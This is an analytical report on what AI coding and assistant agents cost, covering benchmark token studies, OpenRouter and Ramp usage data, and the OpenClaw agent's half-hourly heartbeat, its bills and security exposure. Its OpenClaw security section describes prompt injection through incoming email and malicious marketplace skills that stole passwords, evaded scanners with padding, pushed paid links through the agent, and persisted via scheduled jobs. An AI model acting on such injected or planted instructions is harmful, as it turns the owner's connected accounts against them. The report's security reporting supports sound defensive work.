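In the expensive runs, agents more often reread and re-edited the same files, so a high cost is not a sign of careful work. This doesn't prove that stopping those runs earlier would have done no harm. A run may be long because the agent took a wrong turn, in which case the length is a symptom of the failure.

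Models also differed in token use in ways that the difficulty of the problems can't explain. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had high accuracy with low token use, while Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and was the least accurate. The ranking by token use hardly changed on the 230 problems that every model solved.

Every model failed on another 100 problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on these than on the problems every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. The agents apparently had no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task, so they kept searching and retrying, and the customer pays for those tokens whether or not the agent finds a fix.

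### Changing the description of the task

Smékal kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. He took five problems from SWE-bench Verified and wrote twelve descriptions of each. The fullest had eight sections, including a user story (who needs what, and why), concrete test scenarios, requirements and assumptions. Seven versions left out one part each, and two kept only a small part of the text. Another consisted of nothing but the output of the failing tests, as an engineer in a hurry might paste it. The last gave the solution away, and Smékal used it only as a check. Kimi K3 worked on each description at three levels of thinking effort, 15 times per combination:

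5 × 12 × 3 × 15 = 2,700 runs

Cutting the full description down to the user story raised the cost by 29.7%. This estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59% and a 95% interval that just includes zero. The increase ranged from 13% on one problem to 115% on another. Removing a single section usually made no measurable difference, although runs without the concrete test scenarios took 7% more turns. At low effort, runs given the pasted test output often cost the least, even though that output was longer than the full description for three of the five problems. Telling the agent exactly which cases must pass seems to matter more than good prose.

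Thinking effort affected cost much more than the description did. The average run cost 11.7 cents at low effort and 56.1 cents at the maximum. On four of the five problems, at least 98% of runs succeeded across all effort levels combined, so at least 94% of the low-effort runs must have succeeded. Extra thinking can't have raised the success rate much on those problems, though it might on harder ones.

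None of the descriptions made the cost more predictable from one run to the next. Repeated runs had a spread of ×1.34, so roughly two-thirds of them cost between 75% and 134% of a typical run. For individual descriptions, the spread ranged from ×1.29 to ×1.40. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, the most expensive of four such runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap in the April experiment. Because the spread is proportional to the cost, the only way Smékal found to reduce it in dollars was to make the runs cheaper.

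### Predicting the bill

Bai and colleagues tested whether agents can predict their own token use. Each model inspected the project, ran commands and then, without attempting the repair, estimated how many tokens it would take. The correlation between estimates and actual use was at most 0.39, so the estimates accounted for no more than about 15% of the variation. All eight models guessed too low, especially for input tokens.

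The instructions included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. When two models estimated again without the example, their estimates were even further below the real figures. Estimating also used tokens. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on the estimate as on the task, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 used more than twice as many on the estimate as on the task.

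Running the task once predicts its cost better. Smékal's method uses four problems to estimate how cost changes with the description and the thinking effort, and a single low-effort run of the fifth problem to estimate how expensive that problem is overall. The typical prediction was off by 161% without the trial run and by 36% with one, which cost 11 cents. Ten trial runs reduced the error only to 25%. For individual runs at one effort level, the correlation between predicted and actual cost rose from 0.08 to 0.72.

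The agents made their own estimates before attempting the task, so comparing those estimates with predictions from a trial run isn't fair. If the trial run fixes the bug, there is also nothing left to predict. The method is most useful for recurring work, such as a nightly check of a code repository, where spending 11 cents can help set the budget for hundreds of runs. Even then, Smékal had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of cases.

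A forecast can also improve while the agent works. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small statistical model on 11,712 records from six agent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Before a run started, its average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best existing method. After each completed call, its error in predicting what remained was 27.8% smaller than that of the best existing method. The forecast needs no further model calls, so a harness could use it with little extra computation to warn someone or to decide when to stop a run.

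### What can be saved

The formula suggests that an agent can save tokens by making fewer calls or by keeping the context of each call short. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does some of both. Its tool gives Claude Code a map of the function it has to repair, showing the order in which the function's parts can run or how data moves through it. The agent marks the faulty place on the map, states the change it intends to make, and edits the code. The tool then redraws the map and compares it with the plan. If they match, the agent has a clear reason to stop.

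In one of their examples, the ordinary agent and the one with FlowPlan both found the right file on their second call. Before its first edit, the ordinary agent made 27 more calls, mostly to study related tests, and afterwards it made 21 to check the result. It used 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens in total, while the agent with FlowPlan solved the same problem with 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens. FlowPlan cut calls by two-thirds but tokens by four-fifths, because the average context was also shorter, at about 31,000 tokens instead of 54,000.

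The researchers also tested five other methods with the same two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on three sets of problems.

| Method | Tokens compared with ordinary Claude Code |
|---|---|
| FlowPlan | 0.32 to 0.94 times |
| Forbid the agent to run code | 0.56 to 0.81 times |
| Let a second model shorten the history | 0.79 to 1.13 times |
| Let a separate agent find the fault first | 0.85 to 1.33 times |
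| Use records of earlier repairs to encourage stopping | 0.90 to 1.10 times |
| Show the project as a picture | 0.96 to 1.13 times |

Forbidding the agent to run code worked remarkably well, while several more elaborate methods used as many tokens in extra calls as they saved. With Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, shortening the history reduced total tokens by 18%, but output rose from about 17,000 to 109,000 tokens per problem. Output tokens are the most expensive kind, so the bill may well have gone up.

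FlowPlan's savings in money are also smaller than its savings in tokens, because most of the tokens it avoids are cheap cached ones. Its best result was on SWE-bench Verified with Haiku 4.5, where it used 32% as many tokens as before. If cached input costs a tenth as much as ordinary input, output costs eight times as much, and writing to the cache costs the same as ordinary input, the average run there would still cost about half as much as before.

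Sepidband and colleagues found that FlowPlan made no statistically significant difference to how many problems the agent solved. The differences ranged from 4.6 percentage points worse to 4.5 better, so a small loss remains possible. They ran each method only once per problem, and both models they tested come from Anthropic.

Changing the model can save more tokens than any of these methods. With ordinary Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, Haiku 4.5 used 3.41 million tokens per problem and solved 61.0%, while Sonnet 5 used 0.80 million and solved 73.9%. The two models have different prices, so the one that uses fewer tokens isn't necessarily cheaper.

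### Time and energy

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) is an early measurement of the load agents put on hardware. Its numbers are mainly of historical interest because it used Llama 3.1, a family of models now long out of date. Agents with tools made 9.2 times as many model calls as a method that answers in a single call. Across all the methods, the model accounted for 69.4% of the waiting time and the tools for 30.2%. The model and the tools are hard to run at the same time because each usually has to wait for the other.

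Waiting times also became less predictable. The chatbot finished 95% of its replies within 9.7 seconds. A simple agent finished 95% of its runs within 20.7 seconds on questions that required several Wikipedia searches, and within 50.8 seconds on a simulated shopping site.

Two more elaborate agents used 62 to 136 times as much energy per question as a single chatbot reply. With the larger Llama model, for example, a reply took 2.55 watt-hours, while the two agents' answers took 158 and 348 watt-hours. These ratios are high estimates because Kim, Shin and colleagues chose the settings with the highest accuracy, however much computing they needed. One of the agents first gained 4 percentage points of accuracy from 9 more seconds, but later needed 270 more seconds for the same gain.

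A more recent paper, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), measured the energy used by a whole server running a current model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems. A problem took about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours. The server drew about 1,400 watts on average, so a problem occupied it for roughly 35 minutes. Later turns generally used more energy than earlier ones because they lasted longer, as one would expect with a growing context.

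Per output token, the agent used 63 times as much energy as the same server handling up to about 20 chat requests at once. Most of this gap arose because the server worked on only one agent problem at a time. When the same model solved mathematics problems one at a time, it used about half as much energy per output token as the agent did, so the agent's long contexts and its waiting for tools account for roughly a factor of two. A large provider can serve many customers' agents together, so 830 watt-hours is probably too high for a comparable run in a busy data centre.

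Published estimates of energy use are still few, and they vary widely. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of such estimates, gives 321 watt-hours for a session with a coding agent and 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer. The coding agent figure is based on very few estimates, which range from 41 to 1,200 watt-hours.

### Beyond software problems

Researchers like software benchmarks because they can run tests to check whether a fix works. The tests also give an agent a goal and a reason to stop. Much other work has no test that shows when it is finished. An agent writing a market report, for example, can always look for one more source.

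The input formula applies to any agent whose harness resends the history, but *S*, *d* and *n* vary greatly between kinds of work. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used an average of 50,600 tokens on a set of knowledge questions and 771,200 on questions about long documents. The forecast made before the start was more accurate for the long documents, probably because the length of a document is known in advance. It was off by 4.2% of average use, compared with 15.8% for the knowledge questions.

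Token use varies even among software repair tasks. In the FlowPlan experiment, the ordinary agent with Haiku 4.5 needed only about 15 calls on a set of security flaws and used about a fifth as many tokens as on the other two sets. In the older Llama measurements, web pages filled much of the context in shopping and research tasks, while the model's own writing filled much of it in mathematics.

Benchmarks also leave out the work people do in a company to describe the task, answer the agent's questions and review the result. El-Ramly treats this work as a separate cost alongside tokens and infrastructure, though he hasn't yet tested his model on real projects. Tokens may be a small expense next to the developer's salary when agents are used lightly, but may approach or exceed it when agents work unattended all day.

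Finally, each benchmark run starts with one problem and ends with one answer. Measuring single runs can't show how often an agent that watches a mailbox or a server will be triggered, and the agent's total cost depends on that as much as on the cost of each run.

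## Agent and human traffic on OpenRouter

Measuring agents' share of all AI usage requires data from a company that handles requests from many customers, and OpenRouter is one of the few that publish such data. With one OpenRouter account, a developer can choose among hundreds of models, and OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. Agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter in February 2026, and by August they used about five times as many tokens as people did.

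OpenRouter infers who is an agent from patterns in the traffic, however, so these figures don't show how much work agents start by themselves.

### What the logs contain

For each model call, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the model called a tool. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used these records to study more than 100 trillion tokens, mainly from the 13 months up to November 2025. They could not read any prompts or replies.

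The data on what the models were used for comes from a classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts, from users who agree to this in return for a discount. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens, while programming requests often exceed 20,000 tokens. An agent's context usually begins with the harness's instructions, so the label may describe the coding tool rather than the task.

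### Signs of agents in 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues did not sort the requests into human and agent. They looked for signs that agent use was growing, and found several:

| Sign | Earlier | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens handled by reasoning models | Almost none in early 2025 | Over 50% |
| Average input per request | About 1,500 tokens | Over 6,000 tokens |
| Average output per request | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens |
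| Tokens spent on programming | About 11% in early 2025 | Over 50% |

The share of tokens from requests that ended in a tool call also rose. This share is the most direct sign of an agent loop, but it can undercount or overcount agent traffic. It misses the last call of every run, because that call ends in an answer. In the online shop example, only five of the seven calls would count. It also includes the tool call when a chatbot looks up the weather once, even though such a chatbot is hardly an agent.

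The other signs are weaker, because a person can also paste a long file into a chat with a reasoning model. The programming figures are questionable too, since the study dates the 11% to early 2025 but elsewhere states that consistent category labels only began in May.

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop. Their data don't support this, because they report averages and shares of tokens, and a few very long requests can raise both. Suppose that 80% of requests contain 1,500 tokens and 20% contain 25,000. The average is then

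0.8 × 1,500 + 0.2 × 25,000 = 6,200 tokens

although the median request is as short as before. The more modest claim that agent use grew quickly in 2025 is convincing, since all the signs point the same way.

### The crossing in February 2026

In August 2026 Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, published a chart that compared agents and people directly. OpenRouter classifies each API key, the code a customer's program uses to identify itself, as agentic, mixed or human. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, the class depends on a weighted score of seven signals, including how often the model calls tools, the number of turns and the time between requests. The time between requests is informative because a harness can send the next call as soon as a tool returns its result, while a person has to read and type first.

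| Class of API key | Tokens, 7-day average in August 2026 | Growth since the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 7.3 trillion | 14-fold |
| Human | 1.4 trillion | 2.8-fold |
| Mixed | Not reported | 4.7-fold |

The August figures are almost certainly tokens per day. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) treats them as weekly totals, but that doesn't fit later data. Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* gives 131 trillion tokens a week for agents and 18 trillion for people in late September. If the August figures were weekly, agent usage would have grown 18-fold in about seven weeks. If they were daily, agents used about 51 trillion tokens a week in August, and their usage grew 2.6-fold.

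News reports also disagree about whether the crossing happened on 6 February 2025 or 6 February 2026. Walker puts it in 2026, and the traffic volumes confirm this. Dividing the August figures by their growth gives about half a trillion tokens a day for each group at the crossing, or about 7 trillion a week combined. All of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 was only about half a trillion tokens a week, so the crossing can't have happened in February 2025.

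By late September 2026 the ratio had risen from 5.2 to 7.3, and agents accounted for 80% of the 164 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processed each week.

### What the label "agent" measures

Each API key gets a single class, so if a developer uses one key for both a chat window and a nightly agent, both get the same class. OpenRouter hasn't published the weights of the seven signals, so nobody outside the company can check how it classifies such keys.

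The signals OpenRouter has named describe how calls follow one another but don't show what started them. Exame's *Agentes de IA já consomem 5 vezes mais tokens que humanos* (2026) notes that a person may have started the task behind the agent traffic. The table shows how the label would probably apply in some typical cases.

| Case | What started it | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks a coding agent to fix a bug and watches it work | A person | Agentic |
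| A proposed code change triggers an automatic review | An event | Agentic |
| An agent checks the server logs every night | A schedule | Agentic |
| A program sends 10,000 invoices to a model, one call each, without tools | A program | Unclear |
| A customer chats with a shop's assistant, which looks up an order | A person | Human or mixed |

The first three cases look alike in the logs, although the employee in the first can step in at any moment and there may be nobody awake to do so in the third. The invoice program doesn't fit any of the classes well because it is neither an agent nor a person typing.

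### Looking for agents on Sundays

Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens, economists at Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and tracks its customers' spending, looked for signs of autonomous agents in the timing of businesses' token use. They reasoned that if agents increasingly worked around the clock, token use would spread more evenly over the week. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use instead fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

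How strong this evidence is depends on how much AI people themselves use on Sundays. Suppose that agents running evenly all week account for a share *a* of the tokens, and that *h* percent of the remaining use falls on a Sunday. Perfectly even use would put 14.3% on each day, so Sunday's share in percent is

14.3*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)

If *h* is 6.5, as it is for card transactions, always-on agents accounted for about 42% of tokens in late 2025 and almost none in 2026. But employees may well use AI less on Sundays than they use company cards, which also pay for travel and meals. If *h* is 3, the shares rise to 60% and 29%.

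The evidence for the decline is therefore stronger than the evidence for the low level. But a fall in *h* itself could also explain the decline, if the companies that used the most AI in 2025 were start-ups whose staff worked weekends and more conventional companies have since joined them.

The test can also miss agents that no person starts. Code changes and invoices arrive mostly on weekdays, so the agents they trigger also work mostly on weekdays. Ramp's figures are good evidence against large numbers of agents working day and night, but they provide little evidence about event-driven ones.

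The findings of OpenRouter and Ramp are compatible. If an employee starts a coding agent on a Tuesday and it makes sixty model calls, OpenRouter would count them as agent traffic and Ramp would count them as weekday use. The most likely explanation for both findings is that most agent traffic comes from long runs that people start during working hours, but the two companies have different customers and neither measured this directly.

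### Five times the tokens, but not five times the cost

Agents use many tokens largely because the harness resends the history with every call, but prompt caching makes most of that input cheap. Reports give different figures for the share of agents' usage that comes from the cache. PPC Land, summarising a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), puts it at more than 85%. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* cites roughly 70%, attributed to Walker, and suggests that the two figures measure different things.

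The 85% and 71% figures may be the same quantity divided by different totals. Of the 7.3 trillion agent tokens, 85% is 6.2 trillion, which is 71% of the 8.7 trillion that agents and people used together. If so, 85% is the right figure for agents alone. Walker's own article doesn't confirm this, because it gives no overall share, only 55% for models released in spring 2025 and 88% for the newest ones. That range does show that the share depends heavily on which models customers use.

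Cache rates elsewhere are similarly high. AI Central's *What is Prompt Caching, Anyway?* reports a finding by Requesty, another gateway, that 77% of the input tokens sent to Claude in April 2026 came from the cache. Tom's Hardware cites a call centre consultancy that measured 96% for its own use of Claude Code in September.

At the 90% discount that OpenAI and Anthropic give for cached input, the cost ratio between agents and people depends on how much of each group's usage comes from the cache:

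| Agents' cached share | People's cached share | Agents' cost relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 1.9 times |
| 70% | 50% | 3.5 times |
| 85% | None | 1.2 times |
| 85% | 50% | 2.2 times |

The first row matches the estimate in *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* that agents' bills are about twice as high as people's. That estimate seems to have been calculated as if none of people's usage were cached. But a long chat also resends its history, so the cached share of people's usage is probably well above zero.

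The calculation counts every token as input to the same model. Output costs more than input, and discounts for cached input vary. Google charges 25% of the normal price and DeepSeek charges 2%. Agents may also use cheaper models than people do. According to Walker, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, process about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but account for only 26% of its spending. Walker includes agent steps in the work that has moved to these models. The true cost ratio is uncertain, but it is very likely below five.

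### More tokens for the same money

Token volume is a poor guide to spending because prices have fallen so fast. Between January 2025 and September 2026, OpenRouter's weekly volume rose about 330-fold, while the average price per million tokens fell from 77 to 14 cents. Customers' total spending therefore rose about 60-fold. Large organisations that used the platform in September 2025 have since increased their token use 5.1-fold and their spending 2.4-fold.

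Ramp's customers show a sharper break. Their spending on tokens jumped by 42% in July 2026 but grew only 1.5% over August and September together. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* rules out a summer lull as the cause, because token volumes kept rising. In October, spending on AI rose 1.65% while the average price per million tokens fell 21%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). If both figures cover the same purchases, companies bought about 29% more tokens for almost the same money:

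1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29

Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, described this as a breakdown of the Jevons paradox, the tendency for total use of a resource to rise when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. Strictly speaking, the paradox still holds for tokens, since companies keep using more of them, but that growth no longer makes up for the lower price.

Kharazian's main explanation is price competition. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that OpenAI halved the API prices of two GPT-6 models in September and that Anthropic also made large cuts. Companies have also learned to economise by setting budgets for employees and sending simpler requests to cheaper models. In a KPMG survey that PPC Land cites, 49% of leaders had scaled back agent projects because the running costs exceeded the value.

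The slowdown may not last. Over the 30 days to 23 October, token spending rose 8.9%. Ramp also found that customer support's share of the spending it could assign to a department grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Support agents respond to customers, so a larger share of usage could become independent of staff working hours.

### How far the figures apply elsewhere

OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* put its share at about 1% of global inference when the platform handled 28 trillion tokens a week. Its volume has since grown almost sixfold, so its share may now be larger, but the rest of the market has grown too.

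OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers, and they use many more open-weight models than most companies do. In 2025, roleplay, such as storytelling with a fictional character, made up about half of the open-weight usage on OpenRouter. SaaStr considers OpenRouter's data a fair proxy for global trends because half the volume comes from outside the United States, but customers in many countries can still be unusual in the same way.

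The largest omission from OpenRouter's data is human use, because most people use AI through the companies' own apps, and ChatGPT conversations don't pass through OpenRouter. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and including them would greatly raise the human total. But many coding agents also connect directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the worldwide ratio of agent to human tokens could be higher or lower than OpenRouter's. The growth in agent traffic is more likely than the ratio to hold elsewhere.

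Individual programs can also affect the figures. Hermes Agent reportedly used 1.5 trillion tokens in one week of 2026. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* calculates that this was about 20% of all agent traffic, but it uses the mistaken weekly total. If agents used 51 trillion tokens a week, the share would be 3%.

Ramp's sample is narrow in a different way, because 1% of the businesses account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, the median company in this top group spent $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median company overall. Changes at a few dozen heavy users could therefore move the total.

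The publishers also have an interest in how people read the numbers. Two of the 2025 study's authors work at a16z, which has invested in OpenRouter and also published the August figures in its newsletter. OpenRouter sells access to models, and the payments company Stripe has reportedly bought it for $7.5 billion. Ramp helps companies control their spending, so warnings about AI bills are good publicity for it. These interests don't make the data wrong, but outsiders can't check OpenRouter's classes without the weights.

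The companies that host the harness could count how many runs start with a typed message, a scheduled trigger or another agent's request, because their servers receive whatever starts each run. The timing of the calls and the day of the week are not good substitutes for that count.

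## OpenClaw, an agent that starts its own runs

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and answers through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. By default, it also starts a run every 30 minutes, without a message, to check whether anything needs attention. OpenRouter's traffic data doesn't show whether a person or the agent started a run, but OpenClaw's public documentation describes how the agent starts its own.

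The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created the agent under the name Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. The number of installations Censys could find grew from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week.

### The program on the owner's machine

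The harness is a background program called the Gateway, which Datawhale's *Gateway Operations* describes as the link between the chat apps, the model and the tools. Owners choose a model and usually supply an API key for it. They also connect their email, calendars and smart-home devices, so the Gateway can act through all of these accounts.

If the owner writes "Move my dentist appointment to Friday" in WhatsApp, the Gateway runs the usual agent loop and posts the answer in the same chat. Unlike with OpenAI's Agents API, the owner operates the harness and so also has to set its limits. The agent doesn't run when the computer is off.

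### One heartbeat, from timer to silence

OpenClaw's developers called the half-hourly check a heartbeat. In the version that OpenClaw documented in April 2026, it worked like this:

1. The timer comes due, and the Gateway looks for reasons to skip the check. It skips it outside the hours the owner has allowed, or if the owner's checklist, a file named HEARTBEAT.md, contains only headings and blank lines. If the agent is busy, the Gateway tries again later. None of this requires a model call.
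2. The Gateway adds a standard message to the main conversation. It tells the model to follow the checklist, to leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention.
3. The model receives this message together with the conversation so far. It can answer immediately or call tools first.
4. If the reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK and has no more than 300 other characters, the Gateway discards it. It treats any other reply as an alert.

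For example, the checklist might ask for urgent unread email. At 10:30 the model requests the inbox, finds only three newsletters and replies HEARTBEAT_OK, so the owner isn't notified. At 11:00 the inbox contains a message from a neighbour about a burst pipe, and the model writes an alert. Each check takes two model calls, one to request the inbox and one to respond to what it contains.

Some of the rules had odd results. An empty checklist file prevented the check, but a missing one did not, so owners who had never created the file paid for a model to decide what to do. By default, OpenClaw sent alerts to no outside channel, so an owner who had changed nothing could pay for a check that found the burst pipe and still get no message on their phone. A short alert could also disappear if the model added HEARTBEAT_OK to the end.

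The Gateway sends the standard message as a "user" message, although no user wrote it. With the default settings, this message starts 48 runs a day, and the OpenClaw owner may never have read it. With Claude Code's scheduled tasks, by contrast, a person has approved the saved prompt.

By late November 2026 the developers had turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the first setup now creates one job called "Proactive check", which sends alerts to the owner by direct message. If the owner deletes the job, it stays deleted. The job still runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation, unless the model's provider supplies a different interval.

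### Scheduled jobs and incoming events

Owners can add their own jobs, such as a reminder at a fixed time or a news summary every weekday at seven. The Gateway keeps the schedule and doesn't involve the model until a job is due. Schedules use the notation of cron, an old Unix scheduling program, and it is easy to make mistakes in it. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a job meant to run at 9 a.m. on the 15th of the month only if that day is a Monday. Written in the obvious way, the job runs on every 15th and also on every Monday, which is five or six times a month instead of at most once.

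The agent can also offer to schedule a job if the owner asks for much the same thing several times. It states the plan in plain words. After the owner agrees, it creates the job, runs it once as a test and removes it if the test fails, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*.

At the end of each run, the agent can also propose when the job should run next. The owner sets the shortest and longest allowed wait, such as 15 minutes and four hours, and the Gateway changes any proposal outside those limits to the nearest limit. An agent that tracks a parcel could check every four hours while the parcel is at sea and every 15 minutes on the day of delivery.

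In version 2026.8.1, the developers removed a more ambitious experimental feature, in which OpenClaw picked out follow-ups from conversations by itself and delivered them through the heartbeat. They now tell owners to create reminders explicitly. This seems sensible, since a person who mentions a plan in passing hasn't necessarily asked anyone to act on it.

The third way to start a run is an event. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists webhooks, which let other programs trigger the agent, and Gmail triggers, which start a run when new email arrives. A Gmail trigger lets a stranger start a run and write the text that the agent reads, so it is an easy route for prompt injection. The developers recommend giving incoming mail to a separate, restricted reader agent.

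Event triggers can also be much cheaper than heartbeats. An owner can attach a small script to a schedule, and the Gateway calls the model only if the script reports a change. In OpenClaw's example, a script checks every 30 seconds whether the automated tests of a code change have a new status. That is 2,880 checks a day, but if the status changes five times, only five checks start a model run. The script has to handle its own failures, because a script that breaks without reporting an error looks the same as one that has found no change.

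### The bill for a night of checks

A check every 30 minutes adds up to 48 runs a day, and with the default settings each of them reads the stored conversation again. In February 2026, Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* reported what this had cost one user of Claude Opus. Each check sent about 120,000 tokens and cost about 75 cents, and there were about 25 checks overnight:

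25 × $0.75 = $18.75

Notebookcheck credits the figures to a post on X by an unnamed user. ClawDocs' *Cost Management*, part of an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, attributes the bill to Benjamin De Kraker and rounds it to $20. Notebookcheck names De Kraker only as the source of a separate estimate that conversations and real tasks can add another $20 a day. The price per check is the same in both accounts, so they very probably describe the same night. Twenty-five checks at half-hour intervals take about twelve hours, so they must have begun in the evening.

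In both accounts, the model was in effect checking whether it was daytime, because of the default prompt. The January version, in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), included an instruction to consider outstanding tasks and to check on "your human" sometimes during the day. At night the model first had to establish that it was night, and it received 120,000 tokens of conversation to do so. Checking a clock would have given the same answer for free. The April prompt no longer contained this instruction.

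Prompt caching apparently didn't lower the bill, which works out at $6.25 per million tokens. That matches Anthropic's price at the time for writing Opus input to its cache, a quarter more than the normal input price of $5. The cache expires after five minutes by default, so an agent that runs a check every half hour would store the whole conversation each time and never read it back at the lower price.

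The table applies the same price per token to other settings. It assumes one model call per check and leaves out the short replies.

| Settings | Checks per day | Tokens per check | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 48 | 120,000 | $36.00 |
| Checks only from 9:00 to 22:00 | 26 | 120,000 | $19.50 |
| One check an hour | 24 | 120,000 | $18.00 |
| New session for each check | 48 | 5,000 | $1.50 |
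| New session, and only from 9:00 to 22:00 | 26 | 5,000 | $0.81 |

The 5,000 tokens are the upper end of OpenClaw's estimate for a check that starts without the conversation history. Shortening the context therefore saves far more than checking less often. An owner can also assign the checks to a cheaper model, but a small model's context window may be too short for a long conversation. In the April version, a heartbeat could leave the main conversation on the small model, and the owner's next message would then fail.

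The user could have avoided most of the bill by stopping the checks between 22:00 and 9:00, which would have prevented up to 22 of the 25. The setting for active hours had been in the documentation since 21 January. The more effective settings came too late. According to the documentation's dated history, on 5 March OpenClaw added the option to load only the checklist, and on 14 March it added the option of a new session. The default configuration produced this bill, so it is unfair to blame such bills on a "misconfigured heartbeat", as some users have since done.

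A new session also has a drawback, because the agent no longer knows what the owner said in the chat. If the owner wrote "remind me to buy milk tomorrow" and nobody added it to the checklist or created a job for it, the check will miss it. The owner still has to choose between the two options, and the current "Proactive check" uses the main conversation.

OpenClaw's safeguards against runaway jobs would not have caught this case. The scheduler stops separate background runs after 60 minutes by default and disables jobs that fail repeatedly, but each check in this case was short and successful. A spending limit at the provider would have worked, and Notebookcheck recommends setting one.

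Other reported costs come from active use rather than idling. According to Notebookcheck, the German magazine c't spent over $100 in one day of testing. Reddit users reported spending $8 per half hour, a rate of $384 a day, to let their agents read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### Exposed installations and malicious add-ons

By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Many owners have opened it to the internet, often to reach the agent from elsewhere.

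| Source | Date | Installations visible on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| SecurityScorecard | February 2026 | 40,214, later 135,000 |
| Censys | 31 March 2026 | 63,070 |

The first SecurityScorecard figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and the two later counts come from longform.social, which attributes the gap between them to different dates and methods. An installation can be visible without being open to strangers. Most of those Censys found in January still required an access token, and a scan that Notebookcheck cites found 923 with no password. But SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable. An intruder can use every account the owner has connected.

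SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that the immediate risk is this access, not the agent's autonomy. The exposure figures support that view, but autonomy still adds to the risk because nobody may be watching when an odd request arrives.

Add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, were the other weak point. Anyone could publish one on its marketplace, ClawHub. Koi (2026), a security company, examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. Typically, the instructions listed another program as a requirement, and that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which lowered their share from 12% to under 8%.

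Steinberger first responded by adding a feature for reporting suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink. ClawHub then began to screen skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a scanner called ClawScan. Between February and May, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One contained 22 megabytes of padding to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files. Another worked without malware by having the agent recommend financial products through links that paid the skill's publisher.

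OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that Nvidia would help with the screening. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so its count of five doesn't give a rate. Both Koi and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such attacks.

Some early malicious skills also used scheduled jobs to keep the connection to the attacker alive after the owner removed the skill.

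### Why agents upset flat monthly prices

A flat subscription works if light users balance out heavy ones and if even heavy users have a limit. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* points out that human habits provided this limit. People type slowly, read the answers, go to meetings and stop work in the evening, while an agent can continue for as long as its instructions allow.

The heartbeat shows how large the difference can be. At 75 cents per check, a month of default checks costs

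48 × 30 × $0.75 = $1,080

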